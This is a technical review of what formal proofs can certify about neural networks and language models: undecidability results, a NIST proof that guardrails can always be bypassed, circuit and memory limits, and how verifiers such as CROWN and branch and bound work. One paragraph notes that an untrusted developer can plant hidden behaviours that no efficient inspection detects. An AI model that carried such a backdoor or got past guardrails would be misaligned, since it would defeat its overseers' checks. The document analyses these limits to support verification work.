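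Whether an encoder accepts any text at all is undecidable in an idealised setting. The setting assumes that texts can have any length, that the encoder's arithmetic is precise enough to keep track of every position, and that attention is "hardmax", which uses only the positions with the highest score. The proof relies on puzzles that involve arranging tiles from a given first tile to a given last one, following rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder that reads a text as a list of tiles and accepts it only if the list describes a correct arrangement. Deciding whether the encoder accepts any text would therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution. The result still holds if the number of bits used in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the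 text's length.

The problem becomes decidable when the encoder computes with a fixed number of bits. Such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts an extremely long text, it also accepts some version of that text with a piece removed. It is therefore enough to search texts up to a certain length, though this length may be exponential in the size of the encoder. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for some fixed-precision encoders. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a witness may take exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

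Earlier work left open whether undecidability carries over to softmax attention, the kind most language models use. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Their transformers count how often each token occurs and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution in whole numbers. This result also assumes that the text can be of any length.

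The undecidability results assume conditions that real models do not meet, because real models have finite context windows and store each number in a fixed number of bits. The case closest to practice is an encoder limited to n tokens. Deciding whether such an encoder accepts at least one text is in NP if difficulty is measured against n itself rather than the number of digits in n. The problem is NP-complete for classes that include the hardmax encoders. In theory, then, a single pass through a transformer with a fixed window seems to be about as hard to verify as a ReLU network.

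A context limit can remove the worst examples. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, constructed fixed-precision transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Such a transformer would accept no text that fits in a real context window.

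Adding tools makes verification even harder. Franco and Gershenson report that checking the safety of an agent with finite limits is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. If PSPACE is larger than NP, as most researchers believe, then even the presence of dangerous behaviour can't always be shown with a short proof that is quick to check. They also find that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so certifying each agent would not certify the pair.

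### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that developers put around a model. According to NIST, the proof shows that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. If so, nobody could certify that a guarded system is secure against all prompts.

The proof comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent system of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the guardrails block and n is a large number. For any given n, the statement is true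 for infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of up to n bits and each outputs at most one text.

Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt. A program could then search through prompts and proofs for such a case and output the prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, which contradicts the confirmed statement, so a sound checker can never confirm it.

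The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and x is a prompt that the guardrails already block, so it doesn't follow that some other prompt gets through. For example, suppose a filter lets through ten harmless questions and blocks everything else. The theorem applies to this filter because it blocks infinitely many prompts, but no adversarial prompt gets past it.

Vassilev's version for finite context windows has a further problem. In one of its two cases, a short program can output each blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. The proof counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't confirm the statement. But a sound checker should never confirm a false statement, so failing to confirm this one isn't a limitation. Running the filter on each prompt in a finite set would show which ones get through.

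Vassilev applies the results to systems that contain undesirable information and have to keep users from extracting it. The results leave open whether someone could prove that a model doesn't contain the information. NIST recommends that organisations keep looking for new jailbreaks and updating their guardrails. This is sensible, but the best reason to do it is that attackers keep finding jailbreaks in practice.

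### Worst cases and trained models

The hardness results apply to whole families of networks. Under the usual assumptions, they imply that no fast algorithm can verify every network in a family, but they don't show that any particular trained model is hard to verify. For example, suppose someone sets all the weights and constants in the final layer of a huge language model to zero. The model then gives every token the same probability after every prompt, so a proof of a few lines covers all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, however complicated the rest of the network is. The model would be useless, but it shows that size alone doesn't make absence hard to prove.

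Katz and colleagues also tested their verifier, Reluplex, on networks that people want to use, which help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Reluplex never had to split on anywhere near all 300 units in a row, and it could skip large parts of the search. Albarghouthi notes that Reluplex may still take exponential time in the worst case.

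The same experiments suggest that such proofs could be much harder for language models. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that small changes to one input would not alter the network's advice. When the permitted changes were ten times larger, the proof took about four hours. A claim about all prompts covers the widest possible range of inputs, and language models have far more than 300 units.

Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their hardness proof needs transformers that can count up to enormous numbers. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't do this and may be easier to verify. It is not known whether ordinary training produces the compact, hard-to-analyse transformers in their proof, and they describe the evidence as mixed. A developer can also choose an architecture for which proofs are easier, or reject any model that the verifier cannot handle.

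The argument that a given model may be an easy case to verify is weaker when someone has built the model to defeat the verifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviours that no efficient method will find, even with access to the weights. A regulator therefore can't assume that a finished model from an untrusted developer is an easy case.

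## Theorems that a model cannot do something

Some proofs that a model cannot do something need no verifier, because they depend only on the model's architecture or size. They hold for every choice of weights, so they apply even to a model trained to deceive inspectors. Existing theorems bound how deep a computation a model can carry out in one pass, how much information a layer can move, and how much data the weights can store.

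### What one pass can compute

Computer scientists often measure how hard a problem is by the circuits that solve it. A circuit is a network of gates that each turn several bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so a shallow circuit is fast however many gates it has.

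TC⁰ is a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. The circuits may use threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow polynomially, but the depth must stay below a fixed limit. One simple program must also produce the circuits for all input lengths. TC⁰ includes multiplying two long numbers, but probably not problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before, such as running an arbitrary program.

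Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that on an input of n tokens the network's numbers have about log n bits each, which is enough to record a position in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual argument. A small circuit of fixed depth can replace each operation in a layer, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so the whole circuit has fixed depth. It needs threshold gates because attention averages n numbers. Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that such transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if the input includes enough blank tokens.

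Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a one-pass transformer cannot solve perfectly at every size, including solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence. Both results assume that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as open in August 2026.

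A certificate that relies on a conjecture should name it, because conjectures can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of letters in the formula. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ letters, so it has no practical use yet. But a certificate that assumed the hypothesis would no longer have a valid proof.

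Anthropic and OpenAI both proved another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns circuits that add and multiply, so it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ equals P. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proof from the same month that circuits need slightly more than linear size to check whether all the items in a list are different. Separating TC⁰ from P would require a bound larger than every polynomial, although only for circuits of fixed depth.

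At least two limits on one-pass transformers have been proved without assuming a conjecture. One concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is found by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, for every possible choice of entries, and adding up the products. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC⁰, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that one-pass transformers stay within this stricter version, so no such transformer can compute the permanent of every table.

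The other limit applies to transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real models do. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without threshold gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether most of the bits in a string are 1, so a one-pass transformer with 16-bit numbers cannot do this for every string length.

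These results are much weaker as certificates because they concern inputs of every length. If inputs have a maximum length, a shallow circuit can contain a table of all the answers, so every such problem is in TC⁰ and even in AC⁰. Agarwal and colleagues note that the theory must treat input length as unbounded to compare transformers with circuits. It therefore cannot show that a particular model fails on, for example, systems of more than 50 equations. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that transformers may solve small cases easily. Their results also rule out only perfect solutions, and a model that helped an attacker 90% of the time would still be dangerous.

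### What changes when the model writes first

A model that writes a chain of thought uses the result of each pass as input to the next, so the total depth of its computation grows with the number of tokens it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds to what the model can compute. The table combines its results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

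| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that any program can solve |

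The positive results assume idealised attention and well-chosen weights, so a trained model may fall well short of them. In the proofs, the transformer simulates a simple computer by writing one token for each of its steps. To find the symbol the computer is reading, the transformer adds up the computer's past moves to get its current position, finds the last time the computer was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

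A limit on the number of tokens is therefore a limit on what a model can compute. For instance, transformers with about n tokens cannot recognise every context-free language (a set of texts defined by a grammar of nested phrases) unless someone finds a way to do this in roughly n² time. The best known methods use matrix multiplication and take about n^ω steps, where ω measures how fast computers can multiply matrices. Many experts expected ω to be 2, which would have removed this limit. But OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Matrix multiplication alone therefore won't bring the time down to n², though another method might.

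Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a more general impossibility result that doesn't depend on any conjecture. For any reasonable token limit r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, transformers that may write r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with r(n) tokens.

Le and colleagues start their proof from the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other with moderate overhead, so a similar result holds for transformers, but only for large differences, such as between t and t⁹ tokens. To extend it to smaller differences, they pad inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same computation shorter relative to the length of the input. If r(n) and r(n)^(1+ε) tokens were equally powerful, repeated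 padding would extend the equality to ever larger powers and eventually contradict the result for t and t⁹.

For an input of 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, this roughly compares 1,000 tokens of thought with 2,000. But the theorem doesn't account for constant factors, so it doesn't apply to any single input length. The proof is by contradiction, so it also doesn't identify the problem that becomes solvable. Other theorems do identify specific problems. One proves that it takes exponential time to work out who wins from a given position in chess generalised to boards of any size, so a transformer that writes only polynomially many tokens can't do it for every board. This theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which is a single finite case.

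Developers can at least enforce a token limit by having the software stop the model. But a user could paste the unfinished text into a new prompt and continue, so the elicitation budget would have to limit the total number of tokens across all calls.

### How much one layer can pass on

Circuit bounds don't produce a number for a particular network, but communication complexity can. It studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each of them knows only part of it. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, applied it to questions that combine two facts. Their prompt contains n sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", n sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", and a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" They proved that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

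H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

H is the number of attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel), d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each number.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier knows the question, which asks for the profession of someone's mother. Grace may tell Xavier as much as she likes, including that John's mother is Helen. Faye can send Xavier a message too, but she doesn't know that the question will require Helen's profession, so her message has to cover everyone. There are nⁿ possible lists of professions, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message. Those lists differ on at least one person's profession, and when the question requires that profession, Xavier's answer will be wrong for one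 of the lists.

An attention layer has the same problem. It sets its attention weights at the token "John" before any information about Helen has reached that token, so it cannot pick out the sentence about her profession. Each head computes a weighted average over the whole prompt, and the sentences about professions contribute only d sums and one total weight to that average. The H heads together therefore receive at most H(d + 1)p bits about professions.

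A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. The left side is then 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The right side exceeds this once n reaches 5,335. At eight tokens per sentence, the prompt would contain about 85,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of many current models.

Peng and colleagues also bound how often the layer must fail. If R is the difference between the two sides, the error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions, is at least R/(3n log₂ n), which is about 17% for n = 10,000. The layer therefore provably cannot reach an average accuracy of 84%, whatever its weights are and however the facts are worded, provided that the prompt keeps the mothers, the professions and the question separate. This result certifies that the layer lacks a capability, and it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

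The bound applies to only one layer, while language models have dozens. With two layers, the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. A chain of thought also helps, because a model that has written "Helen" can look up her profession in the next pass. Peng and colleagues say that their bound does not hold for multiple layers. Their results for deeper networks rely on a conjecture about how much memory certain problems need.

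Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first bound for several layers that needs no conjecture. In their task, the prompt describes a series of functions in reverse order, with the last one to apply coming first. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the text describing a function cannot use the results that it needs from later text. Roughly speaking, each layer can advance the computation by only one function. Chen and colleagues showed that a network with L layers cannot compose L functions when

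Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt.

With the same typical figures, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. For two layers, the exponent on the right is 1/256, so the condition holds only if n is at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³ tokens. No prompt will ever be that long, and for 32 layers the number is far larger. A sharper proof may be possible, because even for one layer this formula requires 2²⁵⁶ tokens, while Peng and colleagues' bound for a similar task applies to prompts that fit in a real context window.

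The limit is also easy to avoid. Chen and colleagues show that a small network with one more layer can do the task, and so can a single layer that writes L steps of chain of thought. A certificate based on this theorem would therefore have to rule out even a short chain of thought, a restriction few people would accept in a modern chatbot.

### How much the weights can hold

Storage bounds apply to networks of any depth. Suppose someone trains a model on k random bits and stores its weights in a b-bit file. There are at most 2ᵇ possible files. If the rest of the software is fixed in advance and always picks the most probable token, each file reproduces at most one data set in response to a fixed list of questions. There are 2ᵏ possible data sets, so the chance that the model reproduces the one it was trained on is at most 2^(b−k). If the questions can depend on the data and carry q bits of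 help, the chance is at most 2^(b+q−k).

A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which is enough room for 500 million random 256-bit keys. If its training data contained 600 million such keys, totaling 153.6 billion bits, the model almost certainly couldn't reproduce the full list unless the prompts supplied nearly all of the missing 25.6 billion bits. Asking for "key number 17" supplies none of them, because the question would be the same whatever the keys were.

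Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, prove a similar bound that also covers partial recall. The bits a model has memorised about each item in its training data cannot add up to more than the information in its weights.

They also measured how much models store in practice by training small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a sequence contained 704 bits of information. They measured memorisation as the number of bits that the trained model's predictions saved in describing its training data. As the data sets grew, the total memorised levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of the file added only about 9% to what the models stored.

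Morris and colleagues estimate an overall capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, at which a model with 8 billion parameters would store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 112 million keys. They point out that training may not find the best weights, so their measurements show only that models can store at least this much. A certificate therefore can't use this lower figure as an upper bound. The figure for 8 billion parameters is also extrapolated from models at most one four-hundredth of that size.

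Other experiments give different results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter on a task with random labels. Only the counting bound, 500 million keys in this example, is proved.

Developers can strengthen that proof by storing the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 4 gigabytes, close to the measured estimate, and many models still work well when rounded this way. The bound can also cover some fine-tuning. A common method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original ones unchanged. An adapter with 10 million 16-bit parameters can add at most 20 megabytes of random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter for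 one model's adapter, which would be 2.5 megabytes for an adapter of this size, but that measurement is again a lower bound on capacity.

Most capabilities don't consist of storing random data. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10²⁰ entries, far too many for any model to store, yet a model that has learned to add can produce every sum. Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation for this reason. The counting bound also doesn't show which data are missing, so a model that cannot store all 600 million keys may still store any particular one.

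Dangerous knowledge may also take up very little space. A 20-page laboratory protocol, at 3,000 characters per page, is about 60 kilobytes, and the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model have room for more than 260,000 such documents. Counting alone could rule out a single protocol only if the model had fewer than 30,000 16-bit parameters and the protocol were as unpredictable as random data. Ordinary English is much easier to compress, so the model would have to be even smaller.

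## How complete and incomplete verifiers work

Unlike the theorems about incapacity, a verifier uses the weights of a particular trained model. The main methods trade accuracy for speed in different ways, and a network with two ReLU units is enough to show how:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The output g is 0 when x is negative, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. The claim to prove is that g never exceeds 0.6. A graph of g shows that this is true, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs.

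### Incomplete methods

Interval propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation, computes a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so g is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the claim, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too high because it combines the first unit's output at x = 1 with the second unit's output at some x below 0.5, and no single input produces both.

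Such errors can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the ranges inside a more accurate method with plain intervals. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 for one with six layers.

Better methods bound each ReLU unit with sloping lines, which keep track of how its output depends on x. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output y equals z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the unit is *undecided*, and

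αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. In the example, the first unit has l = −1 and u = 1, and the second has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. An upper bound on g needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, because g subtracts the second:

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so the largest value is 1 − 0.5α if α is at most 0.5, and 1.5α if α is larger. The methods differ in how they choose α.

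| Method | α for the second unit | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | None, since it uses constants | 1 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| Zonotopes | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| α-CROWN | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Researchers began using zonotopes on neural networks in 2018. A zonotope is a shape whose opposite sides are parallel, so the lower line must have the same slope as the upper one. That slope is 0.25 for the second unit.

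CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018) and DeepPoly (2019) let the two slopes differ. The usual rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For the second unit, the area is 0.5 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1, so the rule sets α to 0 and does no better than intervals. The rule tends to work better on real networks. Zhang and colleagues certified input changes up to 26% larger than an earlier method with parallel lines could.

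In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with the unit's upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. The result is a weighted sum of units in the layer before, so it repeats the replacement there, and continues until only the network's inputs remain.

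The final formula is linear, so its largest value is easy to calculate. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

α-CROWN (2021) treats every α as adjustable and improves them all by gradient steps, the same procedure that trains networks. In the example, it would raise α from 0 to 0.5 and so lower the bound from 1 to 0.75. The program can stop whenever it likes, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Here, though, no amount of further adjustment would bring the bound below 0.75.

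### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex region (one without dents or holes) around the graph of an undecided ReLU unit is a triangle bounded by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line. At x = 0.5 in the example, the first unit outputs 0.5, but its triangle also allows 0.75. The second unit's triangle allows an output of 0, and together these two values make g equal to 0.75. Any method that encloses each unit's graph separately in a convex region must also allow these outputs, so it cannot prove the claim.

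In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including interval propagation, zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds the family can achieve. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, to recognise handwritten digits, using images altered to fool it. They then tested how many of the test images the network could get wrong if each pixel changed by at most 0.1. An exact solver with an hour per problem put the share between 16% and 34%. The best relaxation could show only that it was at most 62%.

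The gap was much smaller for a network of the same shape that had been trained to be easy to verify. The exact share was 14.5%, and the best relaxation gave 17.2%. How much the barrier matters therefore depends on how developers train a network. Salman and colleagues also note that some applications can tolerate loose bounds.

The barrier also affects the network from Bollig's notes that returns the larger of its two inputs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output is at most 10, but the triangle gives a bound of 15 because it allows the ReLU unit to output 5 when both inputs are 10. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function.

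The triangle uses only the sum z that enters a unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) used the individual values that make up the sum, which is one of several ways past the barrier. Describing the tightest region may then take exponentially many inequalities, but a program can quickly find one that a given point violates and add only those it needs. Even the fast version of this method gave tighter bounds than the best that triangles allow. The method would not help in the example, because each unit there has only one input.

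Semidefinite relaxations, introduced in 2018, describe each ReLU using a product. A unit's output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The method replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a table, and requires the table to be positive semidefinite, a property that every genuine table of products has. Because the table connects different units in a layer, the bounds can be tighter than those from the triangle relaxation, but they are sometimes looser and are slow to compute. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) verified more images than a leading semidefinite method in about a thousandth of the time.

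A verifier can also relax several units together. In the example, the tightest convex region around both units' joint behaviour gives the exact bound of 0.5. But Mao and colleagues proved that relaxing whole layers in this way is still incomplete for deeper networks. In their example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region containing both points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network takes the first layer's output (u₁, u₂) and computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The minimum over outputs the first layer can produce is 1, but the value at the midpoint is 0, so the verifier returns a lower bound of at most 0. Dividing the inputs into suitable pieces solves the problem, and complete verifiers do something similar.

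### Complete methods

Branch and bound starts with an incomplete method. If the bound is too weak, the verifier chooses an undecided unit and considers separately the inputs that make it active and those that don't. In the example it can split on the sign of x:

- If x < 0, both units output 0, so g = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x. The second unit's input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and with α = 1 its lower line gives g ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

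Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the claim. Interval propagation would still give a bound of 1 in the second case. To prove the claim with intervals alone, the verifier would have to cut the input range into at least five pieces, four of them 0.1 wide.

If a case remains unsettled, the verifier splits it again. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear in each case and the verifier can check it exactly, which makes the method complete.

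In the example, the condition x ≥ 0 shortens the input range. In a larger network, a split may produce a condition such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which cuts diagonally through the allowed inputs, and plain bound propagation cannot use it. Earlier verifiers passed such conditions to linear programming solvers, which are slow and run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs). β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the conditions into the bound.

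Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on g in the case x ≥ 0, still using the original range for the second unit. The lines then give g ≥ 0.75x − 0.25. Without the condition x ≥ 0, x can be −1 and the bound is −1. With the condition, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right side, so g ≥ (0.75 − β)x − 0.25 is also valid. Setting β = 0.75 removes x and gives a bound of −0.25. The verifier adjusts the αs and βs together by gradient steps, and can do so for many cases at once on a GPU. On standard image tests, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

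Mixed-integer programming describes the whole network with linear inequalities and some variables that must be whole numbers. Verifiers that used it date from about 2017. For each undecided unit, the usual "big-M" encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These inequalities force y to equal z if d = 1 and to be 0 if d = 0. A general-purpose solver can then find the exact maximum of g. It usually starts by letting d take fractional values, which turns the encoding into the triangle and gives a bound of 0.75, and then branches on d. The name comes from using a large constant M in place of the unit's actual range, but this makes the first bounds very weak. With −100 and 100 in place of −1 and 1, fractional values of d would allow the first unit in the example to output 50.25 at x = 0.5. Computing tight ranges before calling the solver is therefore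 worthwhile.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. In the example, such a solver would look for an x with g(x) > 0.6. Reluplex (2017) extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear inequalities. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily break the rule y = ReLU(z). It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a unit only if repeated repairs fail. Version 2.0 of its successor, Marabou, adds up the violations and tries to reduce the total to zero, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

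NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, also records any combination of active and inactive units that it finds to be impossible, then skips every later case that contains it. In the example, the second unit is active only if x > 0.5, so it can never be active while the first is inactive.

Most of these ideas are still in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, collected descriptions of the 13 tools that took part:

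- α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.
- CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes.
- nnenum, NNV and n2v use star sets, which are like zonotopes with extra linear constraints.
- Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with the coding agent Claude Code, mixes several of these methods.
- SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if they fail.

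NeuralSAT also took part. Nobody entered Reluplex or Marabou, and none of the descriptions mentions semidefinite relaxations.

Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while computers round the numbers in a network. A proof with a tiny margin may therefore not hold for the program people run.

### Why the cost can double with each undecided unit

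Each split turns one case into two. If the bounds settle neither, the verifier has to split both, so k undecided units can lead to 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about a billion for 30. Since the problem is NP-complete, researchers generally don't expect to find a method that always avoids exponential growth.

The growth can occur even in problems that are easy for people. Suppose a network adds up n copies of g, each with its own input, and we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 0.6n. This is true because each copy is at most 0.5. Without splitting, the best relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 per copy, or 0.75n in total. Splitting on the sign of one copy's input lowers that copy's bound to 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, but doesn't change the bounds on the remaining copies. Branch and bound needs 13 cases to prove the claim for 10 copies and about 12 billion for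 100 copies, although checking each of the 100 copies separately would take only 200 cases.

Cutting planes can remove much of this repetition. They are extra linear inequalities that hold for every actual input but exclude some of the impossible points that a relaxation allows. In the example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5 is such an inequality, and proving it takes two cases. Adding it for each of the 100 copies lowers the bound on the sum to 50 without further splitting. In practice, a verifier has to find useful inequalities automatically. α,β-CROWN derives some of them from information about the units in cases it has already settled.

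The number of undecided units depends on how much the input may vary. If the allowed changes to an image are tiny, most units stay on one side of zero and the verifier never has to split on them. For a claim about all prompts, nearly every unit is likely to be undecided. A language model with 8 billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of these units and recomputes each one for every token. Most current language models also use smoother functions instead of ReLU, and these don't become linear after a split. Newer versions of branch and bound can handle such functions, but splitting only tightens the bounds and never makes them exact.

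### What attention adds

In an ordinary ReLU network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight. Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. To score how relevant one token is to another, it takes a list of numbers from each (called the query and the key), multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, bound each product with planes. If q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k lies between k₁ and k₂, then

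qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂ and qk ≤ k₁q + q₂k − q₂k₁.

Similar planes bound the product from below. When q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the upper planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. Each equals the product at three of the four corners but gives 3 at the fourth, where the product is −1. That corner is q = 1, k = −1 for the first plane and q = −1, k = 1 for the second.

An earlier verifier for transformers, from 2020, always used the first plane. Taking whichever plane is lower would be more accurate, but the result would not be linear. Liu and colleagues noticed that the lower of two values U₁ and U₂ equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂), which let them replace the ReLU with a line of slope α and tune α as α-CROWN does. On transformers with six layers, their method certified changes to a word's numerical representation up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could, but took about 85 times as long.

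In the middle of the ranges, each plane is off by the product of the two half-widths. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, so the planes work well for small changes to a prompt and badly for large ones. Suppose a score is the sum of 128 products, and the verifier's only bounds on each factor are −1 and 1. Its bounds on the score are then −128 and 128. Attention divides the score by the square root of the number of products, which still leaves a range of about −11 to 11. This range is wide enough for a token to receive nearly all of the attention or almost none.

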